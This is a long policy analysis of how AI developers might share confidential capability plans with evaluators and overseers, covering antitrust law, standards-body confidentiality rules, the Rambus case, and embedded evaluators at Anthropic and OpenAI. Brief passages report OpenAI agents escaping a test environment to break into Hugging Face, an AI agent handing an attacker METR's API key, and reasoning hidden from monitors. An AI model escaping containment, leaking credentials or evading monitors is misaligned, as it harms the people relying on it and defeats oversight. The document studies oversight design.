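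Evaluators can return or destroy documents, but they will still remember the contents. A company that wants to show it developed a product without a competitor's secrets can use a "clean room", a project that excludes anyone who may have seen those secrets. Lawyers at The Sedona Conference discuss how to screen such people out. A rival that hires a former evaluator could do the same, but it would need to know which subjects are off limits, and a precise list would itself be a hint. For example, "No work on scoring partial answers until June" reveals that somebody has found something there. The restriction should therefore name a broad field, such as reinforcement learning, even though that excludes the evaluator from more work than necessary.

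A merger's clean team is also temporary. It breaks up if the deal fails, and if the deal closes, the buyer owns the secrets and the team can talk freely. An AI developer will have another plan within months, so an evaluator who reviews two plans a year under a 12-month restriction is always restricted. An organisation that reviews four developers with separate teams of six would need 24 people, about two thirds of METR's staff. It could use teams of three, but they would have less knowledge to draw on and would miss more problems. The restriction also ties people to one developer for years, which may make them reluctant to criticise it.

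Averaging also works less well for AI developers. UnitedHealth and PacifiCare had many prices, so an average could hide each one. A developer may have only one large training run planned for the year, in which case an average would reveal that run's figures. A yes-or-no finding about the run would reveal less.

A merger clean team reports to a buyer who could lose billions if the team misses a problem, and the seller wants the sale, so both want the disclosure to succeed. Intertek's agreement even lets each side withhold any information for any reason, because a suspicious buyer can offer less or abandon the deal. An overseer can do neither, so its agreement with a developer should not contain that clause. The buyer's board can also accept a filtered report because it chose the people who wrote it, whereas the public has more reason to ask for the evidence because it didn't choose the evaluators.

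Developers most fear that rivals will copy their work, but competition law punishes exchanges that make rivals compete less. If an evaluator leaks a training method, the rival that gets it may compete harder, and competition authorities may not object. A developer therefore can't count on a fine like Altice's to deter copying and has to rely on its contracts and trade-secret law.

### When a shared evaluator becomes a channel

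A leak that leads developers to slow down together may break competition law. Suppose an evaluator mentions to one developer that two others will delay their next models until spring. That developer had been hurrying to keep up, so it delays too. Customers wait longer for better models, even though the three companies never communicated directly.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that shows its plan to an evaluator makes no agreement with a rival, even if the rival uses the same evaluator. A company can also legally react independently to what it learns about a competitor. But companies can break the law by agreeing to exchange information, even if they never agree on what to do with it, and they can't avoid liability by passing the information through an intermediary.

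In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an employee accused oil companies of holding down pay by sharing salary data, partly through a consulting firm, and an appeals court allowed the case to proceed. The court considered how concentrated the market was, how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Developers that exchanged capability plans through an evaluator would fare badly on all of these factors, because there are few developers and their plans are detailed, secret and about the future.

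Companies had clearer rules to follow until 2023, when US agencies withdrew guidance written for health care but also used in other industries. The agencies had said they would normally not challenge a survey of prices or wages if an outsider ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. METR's pilot, with four developers, would not have met the five-company minimum.

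In July 2026 they were still working on a replacement for their broader guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked for the new version to include safe harbours (conditions under which companies needn't fear prosecution) for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

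Uncertainty about antitrust law may already have limited the testing that competing AI companies do together. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis on the legal site Lawfare suggesting that antitrust concerns might be holding back joint tests of unreleased models. Ordinary commercial secrecy could explain the limit equally well. Legal uncertainty didn't stop METR, a shared evaluator, from reviewing both companies' internal models in its pilot.

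An evaluator can avoid most of the legal risk by controlling what it tells developers. It should give each developer only the findings about that developer's own company, and send them all the same written questions. It should never tell one developer when another plans to release a model or that another intends to pause. If a danger requires several developers to stop at once, the evaluator should take the evidence to a regulator with the power to order a halt, rather than try to arrange one itself.

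### The subscribers' lawsuit and the dispute over an exemption

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

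According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that day calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded in agreement. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

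Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement, since courts usually look for signs of a commitment, not just similar opinions. But if an evaluator had been passing the companies' schedules between them that month, the allegation would have been much more plausible. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, so even under their theory, a developer can safely delay a model because its own overseer found a fault.

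Amodei had foreseen the legal problem. He wrote that it would help for the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, which he thought it could do without taking part. But the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

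For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slower or coordinated releases. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI because, in that expert's view, the developers had shown that safety doesn't drive their decisions.

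Experts disagreed most sharply over whether safety can justify reducing competition at all. One cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, developers who agree to slow down can't defend themselves by showing that the world became safer. Other experts thought ordinary antitrust analysis could allow genuine, narrow cooperation on safety.

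The Chamber asked about a joint slowdown, which is much harder to defend than letting an evaluator read several plans. The experts' most practical suggestion for the evaluator is a business review letter. Companies describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Developers and their shared evaluator could describe who will read each plan and what information will go back to each company. The reply wouldn't stop subscribers from suing, but the companies would learn of official objections before the evaluator read any plans. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" responses, and developers would need theirs before the training run starts.

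## When several developers share one table: rules from standards bodies

Engineers from rival companies often work together for years in standards bodies, where companies agree on common technical specifications. A standard usually covers only what products need to work together, such as the radio messages that let one company's headphones play music from another company's phone. Each company keeps its chip designs, prices and launch dates to itself.

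Many standards bodies make this division a rule, largely to stay within antitrust law. Si2's *Antitrust Guidelines* (2024), which apply to companies that set standards for chip-design software, forbid any exchange of unannounced information about members' research or future products, including features and launch dates. TIA's *Antitrust Policy* bars people who work on telecoms standards from discussing companies' plans for particular products, "whether seriously or in jest". Under such rules, AI developers could agree on how to measure a dangerous ability but couldn't read each other's capability plans.

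Some standards bodies ban technical secrets from their meetings, while others let every member read them. Many also ask members to declare if they may hold a relevant patent, without revealing what is in it.

### Meetings where nothing is confidential

*RFC 5378* (Bradner and Contreras, 2008) bars anyone from submitting confidential information to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, and lets everyone ignore a notice claiming that a contribution is confidential. A later policy, *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017), counts any remarks, including spoken ones, made in a working group, on a mailing list or in a chat room as contributions if the speaker means them to influence a standard.

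Because contributions to the IETF are public, a company has to decide before a meeting what it can safely disclose. The IETF therefore needs no information barriers and has no secret drafts to steal. The drawback is that some of the best evidence never reaches the meeting. Under the same rule, an AI developer might want a lower danger threshold because of something an unreleased model did, but it couldn't explain why without telling everybody about the model.

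A company can also publish a description of its own technology through the IETF and refuse to let the group revise it. The IETF has long encouraged this, because knowing how existing technology works helps people design the next version. AI developers could publish their internal safety tests on the same terms.

### Drafts that every member can read

The *Confidentiality policy* (2026) of the Bluetooth SIG, which develops the Bluetooth standard, requires members to keep drafts among themselves until the final version comes out and to use them only for the group's work. Other information that a member marks as confidential generally gets two years of protection. The policy lists product plans, road maps and prices among the things a member might disclose, but it forbids any disclosure that would break antitrust rules.

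Other bodies have similar arrangements. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Confidentiality Policy* (2025) lets members use confidential material only for the purpose it was submitted for. PCI-SIG, which standardises the connections between components inside a computer, has opened the first review draft of PCIe 8.0 to members and plans to release the full specification by 2028, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *The PCIe 8.0 Specification, Version 0.3 is Now Available to Members*. Members can start preparing their products long before outsiders see the text.

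A draft that a company shares with one standards body may also reach members of another. SNIA (2025), a data-storage group, signed an agreement with PCI that lets each side request the other's documents and pass them to its own members and their affiliates, unless the holder of a document objects.

The main weakness of such a body for AI is that its members would be rivals. If six developers joined and each sent four people, anything one developer disclosed would reach 20 employees of its competitors. Both the Bluetooth and Connectivity Standards policies also exempt information that the recipient developed independently. A developer could therefore copy a training method it had heard about at a meeting and claim that its own engineers had already thought of it.

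This matters less for a draft specification, because all the members will eventually build to the same text. But a members-only meeting is about the worst place to share a capability plan.

### Declaring a patent without showing it

A company may own a patent that everybody who follows a standard has to use. If it discloses the patent only after factories have switched to the standard, it can charge far more than it could have while the committee could still choose an alternative. Standards bodies therefore ask participants to declare such patents early. But patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months, and a company may not want competitors to read it sooner.

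The IETF requires a holder to declare an unpublished patent application but not to reveal its content. The holder need only say that the application exists and which IETF document or activity it affects. For granted patents and published applications, the holder must give the numbers. It has to make the declaration as soon as reasonably possible and update it when the patent office publishes or grants the application, or when the holder abandons it.

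The duty to declare patents covers whatever a participant knows or would be expected to know in their job, so an employer can't avoid it by keeping its delegates ignorant. Participants don't have to search for patents, but anyone who can't or won't declare one must stay out of the work on that technology. A blanket statement that a company may own relevant patents doesn't count unless the company also promises everyone free licences.

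Other bodies focus on whether the holder will license its patents. ETSI, the European telecoms body, asks members to make reasonable efforts to declare essential patents, then asks the holder to promise licences on fair terms. IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard, uses a letter of assurance. One completed example, Bluetooth SIG's *Letter of Assurance for Essential Patents*, gives the holder's name, contact details and licensing position, along with the standard.

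Under the common patent policy of ISO, IEC and ITU, three international standards bodies, a patent holder can license for free, license for a fee on reasonable terms, or refuse to license. Only a holder that refuses has to give ITU details of the patent and say which parts of the standard it affects. Rules for disclosing capability plans could likewise require more detail where the problem is larger. A developer that expects to stay far below a danger threshold might need to write only a sentence, while one that expects to cross it would add its forecast and its planned safeguards.

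Declarations without content can also become too common to be informative. David Goodman and Robert Myers estimated in 2005 that only about a fifth of the patent families that companies had declared essential to third-generation mobile standards really were. A company risks little by declaring too many patents, but it could lose a court case if it misses one. AI developers might likewise declare every training run potentially dangerous to stay out of trouble, and an overseer would learn almost nothing from those declarations.

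### How Rambus used what it heard at JEDEC

The best-known accusation of abusing a standards meeting is against Rambus, which designed computer memory and made its money from licences. In April 1990 its founders, Mike Farmwald and Mark Horowitz, filed a patent application with a long description of their inventions and 150 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent owner can stop others from doing. An applicant can add or rewrite claims for years and keep the original filing date, as long as the original description supports them.

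Rambus attended its first meeting of JEDEC, the standards body for memory chips, in December 1991 and joined soon afterwards. The members were designing a standard called SDRAM and discussed letting a computer set how long a chip waits before delivering data and how much data it delivers at a time. Rambus's representative, Richard Crisp, reported these discussions to his colleagues, and Rambus worked with its patent lawyers on claims that would cover the features. At a meeting in 1992, the chairman asked Crisp whether he wanted to comment on Rambus's possible patents, and Crisp declined.

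Patent law generally allowed Rambus to write claims with competitors' products in mind. An appeals court had said in *Kingsdown v. Hollister* (1988) that an applicant may do this after learning about a competitor's product. The dispute was over whether Rambus should have told JEDEC.

JEDEC approved SDRAM in 1993 with both features. That year Rambus told members about one of its patents, which covered neither feature. In October 1995 members answered a survey about features for a faster successor, including sending data twice in each clock cycle and adding a circuit to keep the chip in time with the clock. Rambus attended its last meeting that December and resigned in June 1996. The successor, DDR, used these two features as well as the two from SDRAM. Starting in 1999, Rambus told manufacturers they were infringing its patents. Several agreed to pay, and others went to court.

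One of those manufacturers, Infineon, persuaded a jury that Rambus had committed fraud. In 2003 an appeals court reversed the verdict, with one judge dissenting, and criticised "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's patent policy. The majority held that Rambus had to disclose only patent claims that a manufacturer would need to license to follow the standard, and found no proof that Rambus had such claims pending for SDRAM. It also found that Rambus had no duty to disclose claims on DDR, because formal work on that standard began after the company had left JEDEC.

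The FTC thought the duty went further. It filed a complaint in 2002. Its administrative judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners unanimously ruled against Rambus in 2006. They found that JEDEC's members expected one another to disclose patents and patent applications, and that Rambus had deceived them to gain a monopoly over the four technologies. The FTC said that if JEDEC had known the truth, it would have chosen different technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. In 2007 the FTC capped Rambus's royalties, at 0.5% for DDR chips, for example, with the cap falling to zero after three years.

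In April 2008 a federal appeals court in Washington set the order aside because the FTC hadn't shown whether JEDEC would have chosen other technologies if Rambus had spoken up, or only asked it for a promise on royalties. Rambus's silence shut out competitors only in the first case. In the second it merely let Rambus charge more, which didn't amount to illegal monopolisation. The court also doubted the FTC's evidence about how much JEDEC's policy required members to disclose, though it didn't find that Rambus had been honest. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009, and later that year Rambus agreed with the European Commission to charge no royalties on SDRAM and DDR chips for five years and to cap its royalties on later generations.

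A developer could do something similar with a capability plan. If its staff help write a danger threshold for automated AI research, they could argue for setting it just above what they expect their next model to do, or the developer could adjust the planned model to fall just below it. Rules against leaks wouldn't stop this, because the developer would only be listening and arguing.

### What a disclosure duty has to spell out

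JEDEC's members disagreed for a decade about what their policy meant, and by then manufacturers had built an industry on the standard. The table compares JEDEC's rules at the time with the IETF's current ones. The last column is a proposal, and its numbers are only suggestions.

| | JEDEC in the 1990s | IETF since 2017 | A rule for capability plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to declare | Patents and applications that "might be involved" | Patents and applications that may ultimately cover the technology | Any training run with a forecast chance of at least 10% of crossing a listed threshold |
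| Whose knowledge counts | Unclear | What participants know or should know from their job | What the executives and the forecasting team know |
| When | Disputed | As soon as reasonably possible | Within 10 days of the forecast and 60 days before the run |
| Later changes | Unclear | Update after publication, grant or abandonment | Update if the chance moves by 10 percentage points |
| Who sees it | The committee | The public | The overseer |
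| Penalty | Unclear | Sanctions, and perhaps an unenforceable patent | A fine, or a delay to the run |

The phrase "may ultimately cover" closes part of the gap that Rambus used, because it includes patent claims that an applicant hasn't finished writing. A rule for capability plans must also cover training runs that management hasn't approved. Otherwise a developer could delay disclosing every dangerous run by leaving it officially undecided until the week it starts.

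A developer could still avoid the duty by forecasting a 9% chance, or weaken it by giving every run a 50% chance. Comparing old forecasts with results would help the overseer spot this. If a developer gives ten runs a 50% chance each and none crosses the threshold, it is probably declaring too much. Ten large runs take years, so in the meantime the overseer would have to review how the developer made some of its forecasts.

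### Laboratories that see products before launch

Competitors who agree on a standard can have a test laboratory check their products against it before launch, so they don't have to inspect each other's. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories, requires them to make legally binding promises to keep customers' information confidential. Contractors and others who act for the laboratory have the same duty. The laboratory must also tell a customer in advance what it intends to publish. A separate accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, partly by examining its records.

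The standards body then needs to know very little. Under Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Program*, staff look up a product in a database of qualified products and notify the maker if they can't verify it. They don't have to study the product's design.

An AI testing laboratory could work in a similar way. The developer would give it access to a model, the laboratory would run an agreed test of, for example, whether the model helps users make biological weapons, and other companies would learn only whether the model passed. The laboratory couldn't test a plan, because it needs a model to run, but the developer could commit in its plan to sending partly trained versions at fixed points.

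Even a pass-or-fail result depends on how the laboratory treats uncertainty, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to document the rule it uses. Suppose a model fails if it can complete at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and it completes 46 out of a sample of 100. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 10 percentage points either way. A laboratory that looks only at the score would pass the model. A laboratory would fail it under a stricter rule that the model's true ability must very probably be below half. The stricter rule makes more sense for dangerous abilities, and developers should agree on it before anyone knows whose model it will affect.

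Because results are confidential and belong to the customer, a developer whose model fails at one laboratory could also quietly try another. If each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a developer that tries three has a 27% chance of at least one pass. Laboratories could prevent this by reporting the start and result of every test to the overseer.

Testing laboratories can't replace evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, because an agreed test finds only the dangers its writers thought of. The laboratories are better suited to routine checks, which would free evaluators to investigate anything new.

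### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

Leading AI developers already exchange some safety information with each other. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information, described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the current participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

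The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers "capabilities of concern", including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents.

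The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that in the first year members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or dangerous purposes. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms but doesn't describe them.

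The categories don't include compute, training methods or schedules. The closest to a capability plan is "capabilities of concern", under which a member could warn the others that a model has become dangerously good at acting alone. But the agreement is voluntary, and a warning about an existing model is much less useful to an overseer than a forecast about the next one. Overseers also don't receive the information, because the exchange is limited to member companies. The Forum wants to extend it to other frontier developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

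An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how well its limits on use are enforced. The limits would be hard to enforce in any case, because an engineer who learns how a rival taught its model to refuse dangerous requests may find that the same technique makes a model better at following instructions in general.

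The same comment suggests that developers might privately share safety research that they wouldn't publish. The Forum's arrangement is probably best suited to this kind of sharing. It works for information that a developer is happy for competitors to have but doesn't want criminals to read, and few parts of a capability plan are like that.

The Forum also argues that sharing information shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report it, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is reasonable for minor near-misses, but it could mean that six competitors know about a serious weakness and no regulator does. A better rule would let companies share early warnings freely but still require them to report anything that meets the legal definition of an incident, whether or not they had told their competitors.

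### Setting rules for an AI standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed its work on it in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch it without government oversight by early 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies are modelling the body on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

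The AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to 李's Chinese news report *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its planners haven't decided whether it should also test models itself. They don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to new competitors.

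Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, though 李 notes that the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. METR has access to several developers and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so either could do the job more safely if the body kept individual companies' plans out of its meetings.

The body should use different confidentiality rules for different parts of its work. It can draft danger thresholds openly, as the IETF would, because a definition such as "completes half of these week-long research tasks without help" contains no trade secret. Open drafting also lets excluded companies and independent experts object to a threshold that suits the founders. To guard against a repeat of Rambus, everyone who drafts a threshold could tell the body's lawyer whether their employer plans a model that might come close to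 it. Anyone who can't answer should stay out of that discussion, as under the IETF's patent rule.

Test methods need more privacy, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help somebody build one, and a model that has trained on the questions will get a misleading score. Members could draft the methods confidentially, as Bluetooth's members do, and then publish a general description. Only the testing laboratories should hold the actual questions, because even an honest developer might accidentally include them in its training data.

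Incident reports can go to all members if they cover only what went wrong and what others should check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, other developers needed to know how the agents had got out of their test environment, but not how OpenAI had trained them. The overseer should receive a fuller version. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance has announced plans for a similar exchange of findings about threats from AI agents.

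The best template for disclosing capability plans is the patent declaration, with the overseer as its only reader. A developer might declare that a run starting in March has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold for automated AI research, and that the safeguards will be ready in February. The overseer shouldn't share even this with the standards body.

The overseer may still need the standards body to act on a company's confidential plan, for instance by finishing a test before the training run starts. A sudden request would give the plan away, because in a group of three founding companies the others could easily guess whose plan prompted it. The body could avoid this by setting a regular timetable for all its tests, well ahead of any one company's plan.

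## Letting evaluators work inside the company

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026 without working in the company's offices. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). An embedded evaluator could answer many such questions by opening a file or asking its author, and might also find problems nobody had thought to ask about.

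Embedded evaluators will see many things that would help a rival, so developers try to let them read a lot but take very little out of the company.

### How on-site work limits what leaves

A developer that emails a file to an evaluator loses control of the file. If the evaluator instead reads it on a company laptop, the developer can block copying, record who opened what and close the account when the evaluation ends. Evaluators can also experiment on an unreleased model over the company's network without receiving a copy of its weights. But they can photograph a screen or remember what was on it, so the developer also has to limit what each person sees.

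Evaluators need to be able to discuss the company where its managers can't read their messages, even if an outside lawyer holds the log of what they open. One solution is to leave all the evidence on the developer's machines and refer to it by file number in discussions held elsewhere. A message such as "File 212 contradicts their answer to question 3" would help a colleague but be nearly worthless to anyone who stole it.

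Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If they run their private tests on the developer's systems, the developer could keep the questions and train its next model on them, even by accident. An access agreement should specify who deletes the tests afterwards and who verifies the deletion.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gives METR's six-person team company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. It withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It encourages employees to discuss everything else with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

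春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds architecture from evaluators because they also work with other companies and might leak it by accident, which would be damaging, and because architecture seldom matters to a risk assessment. If it does matter, an Anthropic employee can get approval to share it.

That seems a sensible default, but it has an important gap. A new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors can't read, which would weaken a major safeguard. Evaluators wouldn't know to ask for an exception if nobody had told them about the change. Anthropic could close the gap by telling evaluators, for every new model, whether monitors can read less of its reasoning than before.

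Anthropic also requires METR to keep the six apart from METR's other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes the team hard to supervise. A METR manager must either learn those secrets by checking the team's evidence or trust its conclusions without checking. METR could appoint one senior reviewer for each developer and keep that person away from the other developers.

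OpenAI chose narrower projects. It provides a secure on-site environment and gives each evaluator what its assessment needs. The table compares the five arrangements. A checkpoint is a saved, partly trained version of a model.

| | People and time | What they can examine | Who pays | Who decides on more access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Most internal tools and systems | METR takes no fee | Anthropic, which can approve exceptions |
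| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring and some staff | OpenAI supplies computing; Apollo's general policy is to charge market rates | OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR takes no fee | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
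| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks | OpenAI, with a right of appeal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Mowshowitz likens it to contract work | Works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |

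Anthropic is also discussing trials in which nonprofit evaluators pay for part of the embedded work. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

Transluce has the clearest route for disputes. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If Transluce disagrees, it can appeal to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. None of these appeals goes to anyone fully outside the company. Transluce's main protection is its right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

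METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrow but deep, covering only the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it can query the checkpoints, search the transcripts and design new experiments. If METR finds that the monitors missed something, that will be valuable even though it comes from a single run.

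### The complaint that OpenAI promised more

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". When the company announced its pilots two months later, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. In its announcement, Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

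Apollo Research has also complained about its access at OpenAI. In September it argued that outside testing means little unless evaluators have the same access as an employee. In November it accepted less from OpenAI, but said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By December it thought OpenAI was applying even those terms narrowly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

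That would be a serious limit, because one of Apollo's four questions is whether training rewards models for subverting their controls. Suppose training has five stages, and there is a 20% chance that exactly one of them contains such a reward, with each stage equally likely. If Apollo examines one stage perfectly and finds nothing, there is still about a 17% chance that the reward is in one of the other four. Apollo therefore couldn't say that training as a whole was sound, although it could still find a serious problem in the stage it sees.

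OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce's agreement gives some support to the expectation of deeper relationships, since both sides intend a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

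A short pilot is a reasonable way to find out whether the laptops work and whether anybody leaks. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and it could have kept Altman's promise without an industry standard.

A developer has some reason to withhold its Slack messages, which mix safety discussions with gossip, customers' problems and ideas for the next model. But it could let evaluators read every message about an incident from the week it happened. The evaluators should choose the incident, since the developer would probably pick one it had handled well.

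### How METR guards its clients' secrets

Evaluators will remember some of what they learn after they leave, so the developer also depends on how their organisation handles that information. METR described its controls in February 2026.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The lowest is public, and the highest is open only to people on one project. The level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember how secret something is. They can't share a document outside METR unless somebody has marked it for sharing.

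An unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its maker "the playful-panda lab". This feels silly, but anyone who overhears them learns less. Only researchers evaluating the model can run it or read its output, and they work in a private copy of METR's testing code.

New METR employees practise with a colleague who asks the sort of questions they might hear at a party. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what an insider expects. Staff may say that one company's published safety policy lacks a certain part, because anyone can check that. They shouldn't say that no company has a model that can do a certain task, because they test unreleased models and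 listeners may take the claim as inside knowledge rather than a guess.

METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses and reviews each one. It also praises people who handle secrets carefully and asks staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. This is probably important, because the developer needs to hear about a slip quickly, and people who expect punishment will be tempted to keep quiet.

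Even an honest denial can leak. METR tells its staff not to confirm that they *don't* have access to something, because that makes later silences informative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that METR is testing an unreleased Google model, and asks. If staff always decline to comment when METR has the model, and say "no" four times out of five when it doesn't, then a refusal raises the chance to

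0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 68%.

If they decline every time, the rival is left with its original 30%. The rule is tiresome because people have to be evasive about things that aren't secret. It also fails if one colleague regularly breaks it, since the rival can ask that person.

### Two attacks on METR

METR's rules for sensitive projects are strict, but attackers got in through a project that wasn't sensitive. In March 2026 one of its researchers, who had no access to secret material, was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had put the server behind a Google login, but a fault in the AI-written app on it silently switched the login off. METR (2026) says the server was open to the internet for several days.

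An attacker obtained METR's API key by asking an AI agent for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credit on public models over the next three weeks. The developer had given METR the credit free, so this figure was its commercial value and not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

The free credit also helps explain why nobody noticed. METR wasn't paying a bill, so it had no natural spending limit. Its ordinary tests use huge numbers of tokens and produce a lot of odd errors, so the extra use looked like ordinary testing.

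In May, attackers targeted METR. Someone had warned METR that hackers, apparently motivated by money, might be seeking access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent staff fake messages. At about the same time, a public METR website for reading test transcripts had a bug that could let visitors query unpublished data, including some sensitive transcripts that METR should have kept elsewhere. METR took the site down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside security researcher eventually reported it. The attackers had interacted with the faulty part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

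METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It deserves credit for describing its errors in detail, which few organisations do voluntarily.

The attackers seem to have wanted free use of models, so an evaluator with no secret plans would still be a target. METR had already passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, which checks that an organisation's security controls are well designed on a particular date, but that didn't prevent a researcher from putting a METR key on a personal server months later. A developer choosing an evaluator would get better evidence from a Type II audit, which tests whether the controls work over a period of months.

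Both incidents are also reasons to have evaluators work on-site. A thief who breaks into METR can't steal a training plan that has never left the developer's machines, though drafts and notes at METR may still reveal part of it.

### A stricter model from the courts

Lawyers in patent and copyright cases often have to read an opponent's source code. The federal court for Northern California has a model order for this, which companies can adapt to their own case. The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a locked room, with no connection to the internet or other computers. The other side's lawyers and experts can read and search it there but can't copy it to any device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they don't copy or transmit anything.

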